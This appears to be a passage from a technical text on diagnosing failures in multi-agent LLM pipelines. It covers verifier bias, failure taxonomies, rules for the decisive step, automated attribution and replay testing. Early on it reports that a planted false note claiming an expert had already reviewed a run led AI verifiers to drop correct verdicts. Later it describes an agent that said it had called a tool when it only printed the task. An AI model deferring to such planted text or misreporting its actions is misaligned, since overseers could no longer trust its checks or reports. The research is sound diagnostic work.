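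Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, ran a similar simulation that shows how the timing of communication affects a group's decision. Four networks had to decide whether an animal was a cat or a bird. Each initially expected a bird, but their combined evidence favoured a cat. Without communication, two settled on a cat, one on a bird, and one stayed undecided. When they communicated at every step, or only early on, all four converged on a bird. When they communicated only late, the results were much the same as without communication, except that the undecided network leaned towards a cat. This hints that delaying communication can help a group reach the right answer.

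Simulations this small can't settle how to build a verifier, and experiments with language models are better evidence. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) shows that the benefits of sparser communication in a related family of models disappear when the settings change.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four models the full trace of an agent's run and tools to inspect the result. They then added one false sentence saying an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had got right without it. In most cases where a Claude model changed its verdict, it had investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Claude models that investigated for longer were more likely to defer to it.

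Telling the model not to trust earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of the model's wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. A draft answer probably has less influence than an expert's verdict. It also pushes towards approval, which had less effect than pushing towards failure on four of the five datasets. However, traces often contain verdicts from earlier checks, which an engineer can remove before the verifier reads them.

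Reading the draft answer may also distract a verifier from the evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares methods for telling whether a set of passages can answer a question. On invented news stories, four methods that read a generated answer scored 0.503 to 0.520, where guessing scores 0.5. A method that read only the question and the passages scored 0.773.

In the Price pipeline, it is therefore sensible for the verifier to list the facts the question needs, look for them in all eight chunks, search again for any that are missing, and write its own answer before it receives the draft. This order has a weakness when the user also relies on the reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models that checked solutions often solved the problem themselves, found that the final answers matched, and then overlooked faulty steps. A verifier that has reached "Price"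 by itself should still check that the draft gives the right number of years.

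## Naming the failure and deciding which step caused it

When a wrong answer gets past the verifier, an engineer still has to name the failure, so that colleagues can recognise it when it happens again, and find the step that caused it. These are separate jobs, although people often treat them as one. A label such as "incomplete verification" may describe only the last symptom of something that went wrong much earlier.

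### Three ways of counting failures

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes lists of failures organised by the structure of a system, the stages of a run, or the causal history of an error. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is organised by structure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived MAST's 14 failure modes from 150 traces they analysed with expert annotators.

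| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification, disobeys its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | The conversation restarts, or an agent fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its own reasoning |
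| Task verification | The run ends too early, nobody fully checks the result, or the check is wrong |

Annotators applying the modes agreed with a kappa of 0.88, which is high, since kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. That result doesn't carry over to the whole dataset of 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, a language model did the labelling.

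In MAST, a failure is a mode that occurs somewhere in a run. A run can have several, and Cemri and colleagues also found failure modes in runs that succeeded, so a mode's presence doesn't show that it did any harm. Some of the traces can't be used to check for harm, because they have no verifiable outcome or nobody could reproduce them. *MASIF* (2026) left those out and reused the other 1,048.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports individual errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents answering research questions and repairing software. Four annotators read the spans, the recorded units of work, in order. For each error they recorded the span, a category, the evidence, and the impact (low, medium or high). They marked 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans, under three headings: reasoning (such as misreading a tool's output), system execution (such as a missing password),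 and planning and coordination (such as losing track of the goal).

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors, and the annotators rated about 44% of these 353 as low impact. The mix is partly artificial, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. In one trace with a more serious error, an agent said it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but the code it wrote only printed the task.

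Counting every error requires clearly separated categories, and some of TRAIL's overlap. In one trace, an agent tried to list a repository's files and instead printed the first 20 characters of the list, one per line. The annotators recorded this as both resource abuse and a formatting error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) argues that "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" also overlap, and that annotators placed related errors in the tool's span in some cases and in the model's in others.

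The third collection, AgentErrorBench, uses a narrower unit of analysis. In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) annotated failed runs on household tasks, research questions and simulated online shopping. They looked for the root-cause error, which spreads through later decisions until the task fails. They classify errors as memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level errors.

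An engineer who labelled the Price run under each scheme would end up with different records.

| Scheme | Unit of failure | Likely record of the Price run |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | A mode that occurs in the run | Nobody checked the result |
| TRAIL | Each error, located in a span | Poor retrieval at the reranker; instruction non-compliance at the generator, which should have declined |
| AgentErrorBench | The error that set off the others | The reranker's ordering, although none of the five headings suits a reranker well |

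### Failures that belong to an interaction

Most of these labels describe what one component did. A failure belongs to an interaction if every component acted correctly given its input and instructions, but the combination still failed. In the connector example, for instance, both agents reported correct probabilities that were useless together.

MAST's inter-agent category is only a rough guide to failures between agents, because it includes mistakes that an agent makes by itself. When an agent acts against its own reasoning, reading its output is enough to find the mistake. Recognizing that an agent withheld information also requires knowing what the other agents needed.

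*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three examples from teams of agents that estimated probabilities for numbered markets. In one, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a minority that was right. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents trying to reach consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. The first two examples fit MAST categories, but the third does not clearly fit any, and it is hard to say which agent made a mistake by moving towards the others.

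MAST also misses some failures that occur when agents work for different people and hold private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its failure modes with MAST's. "Delegation without integration" corresponds to ignoring another agent's input, but "undiscovered capability" has no counterpart. That failure seems much like the sentencing index's absence from the router's list, where neither the index nor the router was faulty.

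One respondent to a survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) wrote that in multi-agent systems "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents", ahead of failures of single tools. That is one person's experience, but there is reason to expect interaction failures to last longer than single-component failures, because engineers usually test components one at a time and each component involved in an interaction failure can pass its own test.

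### Three rules for the decisive step

The decisive step is the step that an engineer, following a stated rule, blames for a failed run. A run τ has steps 1 to T, and F(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

Under the first-error rule, the decisive step is the earliest one that went wrong:

t = min { i : step i erred }

Leung and colleagues' annotators followed this rule when they sorted wrong answers by stage. For 142 failed runs, *Aegis* (2025) describes a variant that attributes each failure to the first unsuccessful subtask, ignoring slips that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome.

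Under the reversal rule, it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that results from correcting step i and letting everything after it unfold again. Then

t = min { i : step i erred and F(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the target this way, following the earlier benchmark Who&When. The formula leaves implicit the condition that step i was a mistake, but the condition is needed because a sensible question in step 1 might have a lucky rewording that would also have saved the run. That wouldn't make the original wording a mistake.

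Under the no-return rule, it is the earliest step after which the run can't succeed. Write τ≤ᵢ for the first i steps and ⊕ for adding a continuation c to them:

t = min { i : F(τ≤ᵢ ⊕ c) = 1 for every feasible continuation c }

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. The rule depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". If that covers any text a model could conceivably produce, hardly any run is lost before its final step, because the last component might always guess the right answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each component's role, so a mistake counts as recoverable as long as a later component has the job of catching it. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should notice but doesn't, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

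### A run on which the rules disagree

In the earlier example, an appeal court has cut Price's sentence to three years, one year less than Torres's. A user asks who has the longer sentence, and this five-step pipeline wrongly answers "Price". Its retriever is a model that writes its own searches.

| Step | What happens | Did it err? | Answer if only this step is corrected | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
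|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Passes on the question with the wrong initial for Torres | Yes | Still "Price" | Yes |
| 2. Retriever | Finds both original judgments and misses the appeal | Yes | "Torres" | Yes, if the verifier finds the appeal |
| 3. Generator | Drafts "Price, by eight years to four" | No, given its input | No mistake to correct | Yes, if the verifier finds the appeal |
| 4. Verifier | Approves the draft without the search for later rulings that its prompt requires | Yes | "Torres" | No |
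| 5. Release rule | Sends out the approved answer | No | No mistake to correct | No |

The decisive step is step 1 under the first-error rule, step 2 under the reversal rule and step 4 under the no-return rule. Each rule is applied correctly, so an engineer who reports "the planner", "the retriever" or "the verifier" without naming the rule tells colleagues very little.

The answer under the no-return rule also depends on what the verifier was asked to do. If the prompt had asked it only to compare the draft with the retrieved passages, it would have done its job properly, and nothing after step 2 could have been expected to find the appeal. The decisive step would then be step 2, even though the pipeline might have produced exactly the same text at every step.

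Researchers sometimes switch rules without noticing. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction could reverse the failure, but its example fits the no-return rule better. In the example, an early search loses the real information and the agent later invents content. The paper treats the invention as decisive because a step after the search could still have recovered the information. However, correcting the search would also have reversed the failure, and the search came earlier.

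For the original question about Price and Torres, without the appeal, the reranker is the decisive step under both the first-error and reversal rules. Under the no-return rule, the decisive step is the cut to five chunks, because Price's passage was still on the list until then. If a refusal counts as an acceptable outcome, the run was still recoverable when the generator started, so the generator becomes the decisive step.

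### Runs with several mistakes

In the five-step run, correcting either the retriever or the verifier would have produced the right answer. Choosing the earlier one is a convention, which Liao and colleagues take from how annotators labelled Who&When. An engineer who records only the earlier step leaves out a second way to prevent the failure. Runs like this may be one reason independent judges disagree so often. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models looked for the root cause of 1,496 failed runs and were unanimous on only 766.

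In other runs, no single correction is enough. Suppose a user asks for the total length of the two sentences, and two subagents each report an outdated figure. Correcting one still leaves the total wrong, so no step satisfies the reversal rule. Wang and colleagues then choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. With a pass-or-fail score, neither correction alone changes the score, so the two steps tie. With a graded score, such as how many years the total is off, the step with the larger error becomes decisive. It would be more useful to report the smallest set of steps that have to be corrected together, which in this case is both subagents' steps.

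### Steps that never happened

The verifier in the example failed by not searching, so the trace contains no text to mark as wrong. An annotator can find the error only by comparing the trace with the verifier's prompt, and if the prompt doesn't mention appeals, there is no error to find. TRAIL attaches each error to a span, so it has to attach an omission to a span in which something else happened.

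*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) defines a failure as a missing mechanism. Its judges read a conversation between agents and check whether the agents confirmed what they had told each other, asked questions, and integrated the answers. Agreeing on what is missing is hard, however, and four experts judging whether agents had confirmed shared information reached a kappa of only 0.398.

Omissions are also a problem for the reversal rule. In the team where nothing opened both subagents' files, correcting an existing step can't make the comparison happen. The comparison requires an additional step, and the rule doesn't determine which component should have taken it.

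Endless repetition is a similar problem, because when an agent runs the same fruitless search until its budget is gone, no single search is much worse than the others. Liao and colleagues look for the earliest step that started the loop or kept it going. Under the no-return rule, the decisive step comes later, when the remaining budget is too small to finish the task even if the agent changes its approach. That point depends on the total budget, which the agent may never have known.

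### Runs that vary when repeated

All three formulas treat a run as if the same steps always led to the same result. Language models vary, so correcting a step and rerunning the rest once can give a misleading answer. In the five-step example, suppose the retriever finds the appeal in nine runs out of ten, the verifier remembers to search in four out of ten, and everything else works. Before step 2, the chance of a right answer is

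0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

If the engineer corrects the wrong initial in step 1 and reruns the pipeline, it will probably give the right answer, but only because the retriever gets another try. The engineer would then blame a typing error that made no difference. Two comparisons prevent this mistake.

| Step | Success if the step is corrected | Success if its original output stays in place | Success if the step runs again uncorrected |
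|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 2. Retriever | 100% | 40% | 94% |
| 4. Verifier | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The difference in results between using a corrected step and using its original output shows whether that output contributed to this failure. The difference is zero for the planner, 60 points for the retriever and 100 for the verifier. Rerunning the step without the correction shows whether the component is likely to repeat the mistake. The retriever's miss was unlucky, but the verifier neglects its search more often than not.

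Repetition also weakens the no-return rule, because a small chance of success may remain almost to the end. An engineer could instead look for the first step after which the chance of success is at or below some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, that is step 2, after which the chance is 40%. With a threshold of 10%, it is step 4. Because the threshold is a choice, it belongs in the report with the result.

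Chen and colleagues test candidate steps by correcting them and watching only the next three steps. They found that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not save a long run. They also found that random variation grows as the run goes on. Their test is a reasonable way to check whether a component's immediate behaviour improves, but it can't show that the run would have succeeded, as the reversal rule requires.

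### Whether a component can be blamed for the arrangement

In the Price pipeline, the rule that kept five chunks worked exactly as an engineer had written it, but it was part of the reason the answer was wrong. Is it fair to blame the rule, or any component, when the fault is in how the parts fit together?

Attributing a failure to the arrangement is useful in practice. An arrangement consists of prompts, links, limits and lists that somebody wrote, so an engineer knows where to start when a report names one of them instead of just the system. In a team of agents, arranging the work is also often a component's own job. If an orchestrator splits a task badly or picks the wrong subagent, it has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues attribute 18% to 29% of the failures in their benchmark to orchestrators and planners.

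The argument against blaming one component is that replacing it may change nothing. Cemri and colleagues improved agent teams by redesigning them while keeping the same model, which would be hard to explain if the model were at fault each time. Accidents can also come from interactions among parts that all work as designed, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* concludes that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system. The way researchers collect labels hides these system-level faults. According to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, three experts had to name a single responsible agent and a single step for every failed run, even if they thought the arrangement was at fault.

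An engineer can test whether a pipeline failure came from a component or from the arrangement around it. The engineer first gives the component's exact input and instructions to the best model available. If that model also fails, it is unfair to blame the original. The engineer then restores the original component and changes only what reaches it. If the run now succeeds, the arrangement was at fault.

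Given the same five chunks, even a perfect generator could only have declined to answer, whereas the original generator would probably have answered correctly from all eight. By this test, cutting the eight chunks to five was a fault in the arrangement. The reranker was also at fault, because a better one would probably have ranked Price's passage higher. The two findings are compatible, and both should go in the record.

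The test can wrongly attribute a failure to a component if the substitute is very strong. An excellent model substituted for the verifier might look for an appeal without being asked, but that doesn't show that the ordinary verifier failed at its assigned task. It seems fair to attribute a failure to a component only if it had the information, instructions and means to do better. Otherwise the decisive step is a design decision made before the run began, and the record should include that decision and who can change it.

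### Which rule to use

For repair, the reversal rule is the most useful because it identifies changes that would have worked. The engineer should ignore the word "earliest", list every correction that would have saved the run, and compare how much work each would take. In the five-step run, adding a line about appeals to the retriever's prompt might be enough, and so might a release rule that blocks any draft if the verifier ran no search for it. The release rule would also catch retriever mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

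The first-error rule is better for evaluating components if the engineer applies it to every run, including the successful ones, and rates each error's impact so that a wrong initial counts less than a missed judgment. Under the no-return rule, adding an excellent verifier would make the retriever's record look better without improving the retriever. Evaluators also need to rule out failures that no component caused. Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that an agent may fail a benchmark task because the specification is ambiguous, the test is unreliable or the environment is broken.

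The no-return rule comes closest to how people assign responsibility to one another, because it considers who had a duty to catch the mistake and a real chance to do so. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, because a designer could add "check everything" to the verifier's prompt and make nearly every failure the verifier's. A duty should therefore count only if the verifier received the evidence and tools to carry it out. A model can't answer for a failure the way an employee can, so responsibility ultimately lies with the people who gave it the duty and approved the arrangement.

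The choice of rule matters even to researchers who never repair a pipeline. A program that identified the retriever as the cause of the failure in the five-step run would be right under Who&When's definition and wrong under TraceElephant's.

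## Finding the responsible step automatically

Programs that look for the decisive step are usually language models reading a trace, and researchers score them against steps that people marked by hand. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* started this line of work in 2025 with the benchmark Who&When, whose labels follow the reversal rule. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams that answered questions using web browsers, files and code. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team to suit the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the runs, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels until they discussed them.

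The benchmark's creators tried three ways of using GPT-4o, then a leading model.

- Whole trace: the model receives the question and the complete trace in one prompt and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model receives the trace one step at a time and says whether a mistake has occurred. The search ends at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the trace contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and so on until one step is left.

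The table gives the results when the model also had the right answer to the question.

| Method | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step | Tokens, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | None |
| Whole trace | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 87,720 |
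| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole trace was the best way to find the responsible agent, but on short runs it found the responsible step less often than guessing did. Reading step by step found the step more often but took five times as many tokens. Binary search can't recover if it chooses the wrong half. Searching a 100-step trace takes seven choices, so a model that made each one correctly 80% of the time would find the step in 21% of runs. On runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods scored close to zero.

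The methods did better on the whole collection than on single runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the member of Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often. This may be all an engineer needs to decide which component to work on.

### Newer models on the same runs

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on part of the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 found the marked step in 51% of short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and 36% of long runs, which averaged 29. All the percentages in the study are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which implies about 63 short and 28 long runs. On those counts, Opus 5 was right on 32 short runs and 10 long ones, with wide 95% intervals of 39% to 63% and 21% to 54%.

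These sets are too small to rank the models. The older Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by one run on the long runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra beat Opus 5 by one run on the short runs. The results do show that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50% on the 126 failed runs in CatchBench, which are the short runs of Who&When, and these scores are consistent with that improvement. A current model still names the wrong step about half the time on a run of nine steps.

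*VERSE* (2026) compares a model's diagnoses of 208 failed coding runs with human labels, and reports that the model can identify the kind of failure from a trace far more reliably than it can identify the responsible step.

### Tracing an error back through the steps that used it

Many steps after a mistake look wrong only because they repeat it. Dependency-graph methods, such as that of Liao and colleagues, try to separate the original mistake from its repetitions by working out which steps used information from which others.

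1. From the question alone, a model writes down what a correct result must satisfy. It then finds the step near the end where the failure becomes visible.
2. It groups the steps into subtasks and links each step to the later ones that used its information.
3. Starting from the visible failure, it follows the links backwards and keeps only the steps that fed into it.
4. It goes through these steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes form or gets corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
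5. It picks at most two candidates from the links and two from the loops, and judges for each whether repairing that step would have prevented the failure.

In the five-step run with the missed appeal, the links lead from the released answer through the verifier and the draft to the retriever's list of judgments. They also lead to the planner's wrong initial, which the method's last step should discard because correcting it would change nothing. No link leads to the appeal because no step used it. To catch such omissions, the method runs simple checks for required actions that no agent took.

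Compared with the best earlier method, this raised step accuracy on Who&When by 4.40 points on short runs and 3.45 on long ones. Wang and colleagues add a link only if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one, and report gains of up to 8.27 points. Their method also uses the correct answer, so it suits testing better than live use. Neither method reruns anything, so a model's judgment that a repair would have worked is a prediction, and it can be wrong in the same way as the model's first reading.

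### Programs trained on labelled failures

A small program trained on labelled failures takes much less compute to run, but labelling thousands of failures by hand, at 27 minutes each, is too slow. Researchers therefore create failures artificially. *StepFinder* (2026) used a language model to rewrite failed runs with a different mistake at a known step, producing 4,168 training runs. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast*, contains 12,326 runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed.

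In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a network that represents each step together with the steps before and after it and the record of the agent that took it. The network found 63.3% of faulty steps in one test collection, compared with 52.7% for StepFinder and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an ordinary prompt.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did better with a simpler method. Its program converts each step into counts of words and word fragments. In training, it compares the faulty step of a run with the other steps in that run and learns which features tend to mark the faulty one. It then scores the steps of a new run and picks the one with the highest score. This takes about nine milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The table gives the share of faulty steps each method found.

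| Method | Inserted errors (Who&When Pro) | Natural failures (TraceElephant) | Natural failures (short Who&When runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% | 37.5% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without training on the benchmark | 62.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Always the last step | 29.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

All of these methods do far worse on natural failures. One reason may be that inserted errors are written differently from the text around them. When Duan and colleagues removed the question and masked the content words in every step, their program still found 86.75% of the inserted errors, so it can hardly have relied on what the steps meant. On agent frameworks not in its training data, it found 49.0% of the errors, no better than always naming the last step (49.4%).

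On the natural failures in TraceElephant, RecordRoute beat Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, by seven runs out of 218. On the short Who&When runs, it scored well below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It may still be useful for making a shortlist, since its top three candidates included the marked step in 77.8% of those runs. But the runs average about nine steps, and listing the first three steps would have included the marked one in 51.6% of them.

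### What a model's activations reveal about the failing step

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models encode more about the failing step than their answers show. They had seven open-weight models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, read failed runs, and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each step. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the activations at the marked step from those at other steps. For each new run, they chose the step that the probe scored highest.

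In a second experiment, called grafting, the researchers changed the model's answer. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Some heads attended mainly to the failing step, and others most influenced the step number the model wrote. The researchers took a vote among a few heads of the first kind to pick a step, and strengthened the signal for that step inside a few heads of the second kind.

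| Share of steps found, range over the seven models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11% to 24% | 4% to 18% |
| Grafting | 22% to 38% | 11% to 29% |
| Probe | 37% to 48% | 18% to 29% |

For the largest Qwen model on short runs, prompting found 14% of the failing steps, grafting found 30% and the probe found 48%, so grafting closed about half of the gap between prompting and the probe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about which step failed but don't report it.

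The probe results alone don't establish that. The probe learned from labelled runs and the prompted model did not, so some of what looks like the model's knowledge may come from the probe's training. The probe could also have learned cues that have little to do with the error, such as where mistakes usually occur in a run or the wording that accompanies them. Zheng and colleagues report no test that rules this out, and RecordRoute's results suggest that it matters. Using word counts and no language model, RecordRoute found 37.5% of the responsible steps in the short Who&When runs, about the same as the weaker probes found in a subset of those runs.

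Grafting is better evidence than a probe, because it changes what the model writes without any label for the run in question. But choosing the heads that vote required labelled runs, so the method still depends on labels. In the terms introduced for the Price question, a probe shows at most that information about the failing step is recoverable from the model, while grafting makes some of it usable. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so an engineer can't apply them to a commercial model available only through an interface.

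### Runs of more than a hundred steps

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks such as repairing software and planning trips. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end of the run. In one run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later agents repeatedly checked the budget and corrected a different sum, but not the hotel price.

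The paper's own method, RCTA, splits the trace into segments and has a model summarise each one and propose suspicious steps. Software then fetches the original text of those steps, along with the instruction the acting agent had received. In a final call, a model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or began with the agent that carried it out. The table compares RCTA with five other methods, including ECHO, in which several model calls analyse the trace and vote, and FALAT, which uses a dependency graph.

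| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 1,140 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 30.0% |

Dependency graphs didn't help here, since FALAT, which uses them, did worse than reading the whole trace. RCTA's lead is large, but it isn't clear which part of the method produces it. Removing any one part lowered the score, but none of the drops was statistically significant. RCTA found the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs, only 10.8 points more than the 40.3% it would have got by always naming the role that fails most often on that kind of task.

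People find long runs hard too. When two annotators independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between annotators on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. LongRCA Bench's final labels are probably better than a single annotator's first choice, because two experts reviewed the disagreements and the researchers dropped 60 runs that stayed ambiguous or poorly supported. Even so, a mismatch with one label doesn't prove that a program is wrong.

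### Why the log needs inputs

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the decisive step from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant to measure how much the inputs matter.

The researchers ran three systems and kept the 220 failures out of 380 runs. Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, produced 85 of them, Magentic-One produced 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, produced 44. A small program between each system and its language model copied every request and response, so the researchers didn't have to alter the agents. Each trace also includes the prompts, the list of tools and the system's code. Three annotators first identified the responsible component and step independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's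 alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

The best method that only read the trace was a GPT-4o agent that could look up any step's input or output on demand. Chen and colleagues ran it on complete traces and on traces with parts removed.

| What the agent could read | Right component | Right step |
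|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata (prompts, tools, system design) | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The agent found 17% of the responsible steps from outputs alone and 30% from the complete trace. Most of the difference came from the inputs. In the Price run, for example, only the generator's input showed that it had never received the missing sentence.

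Early mistakes are hard to find even with a complete log. In Magentic-One's runs, the agent found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look sensible until the work based on it fails. These results come from GPT-4o, so current models would probably score higher throughout, but they would still need the inputs.

### Running the failure again with one step changed

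Chen and colleagues also measured how much their three-step replays help. The agent proposed up to three candidate steps and wrote down what each should have produced. Software then reran the failure with each candidate's input changed to steer it away from the mistake. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, about six runs out of 220. Replay could only choose among the agent's candidates, so it couldn't help when the marked step wasn't one of them.

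Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dispense with human labels and score a diagnosis by whether it works. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and names a step t and a replacement action a′. Software restores the shop to its state before step t and carries out a′, and the original agent continues alone. The score is

causal repair = success rate after a′ − success rate after the original action

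with five continuations for each. This is the same comparison as for the retriever and the verifier in the five-step run, so a repair earns no credit for successes that the agent would have had anyway.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points, on 62 failures that the agents made consistently, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. For five of the failures, no model produced a repair. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

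Canale and Soulis mention this last result because other researchers had found that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some labeled benchmarks. Not every such benchmark has this flaw. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the labeled step was almost never the last one in TraceElephant or in the short Who&When runs. Anyone who evaluates a diagnosing program should still run the last-step rule first. The replay score also differs from a label because it credits any repair that works, even if an earlier mistake started the trouble. For someone who wants to fix the pipeline, a working repair is usually what matters.

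A replay is informative only if it restores the situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a model. The continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which tool calls fail. Once they included this position, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

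The final pass or fail result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would also have missed the problem. Engineers often can't replay a commercial model's run exactly, so they can only compare success rates over repeated runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that even a careful reader of a finished trace can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. This is right for a claim about one run. But replay takes time and requires an environment that can be restored, and reading the trace is still the only practical way to decide what to replay.

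### A debugging procedure

The order below puts cheap and reliable checks first.

1. **Log what each component received.** Save every input exactly as sent, every output, and every tool call with its result. Record the versions of the prompts, tool descriptions, models and code. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system, adds recent changes to these and the version of the program that judged the run a failure. If an agent can send emails or issue refunds, save the state before each such action, including the position of any random-number generator. Strip private data before storing the log.
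2. **Confirm that the run failed.** An ambiguous specification or a broken test can make a good run look bad. Write down the right answer, since it helps the diagnosis. TraceElephant's agent found 30% of the steps with the answer and 26% without it.
3. **Rerun the unchanged pipeline about five times.** If it usually succeeds, the failure was partly bad luck, and a check that catches it may be a better investment than a search for one faulty step. Canale and Soulis treated a failure as systematic only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts.
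4. **Search the log for the missing fact.** Find the last input that contains it and the first later input that should contain it and doesn't. In the Price run, a text search for the eight-year sentence leads straight to the cut after reranking. In larger retrieval pipelines, compare recall stage by stage.
5. **Ask a strong model for three candidates.** Give it the complete trace, the right answer and the rule for the decisive step, and ask for the evidence and a proposed repair for each. If the trace is very long, have the model summarise segments first, but make it read the original text of the suspicious steps and of the instructions behind them. A second model that agrees adds only a little confidence, since models share many of their mistakes.
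6. **Replay if the candidates would lead to different repairs.** Work in a copy of the environment, so that no customer gets a second refund. Replay the run unchanged first, and compare it with the log. Then change one thing at a time. *CARE* recommends varying the model, the prompt and the tool separately. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a cheaper test that keeps everything before a step fixed and changes only what the model can read there. It can show whether a fact was missing, degraded, buried in other text or mixed with misleading material.
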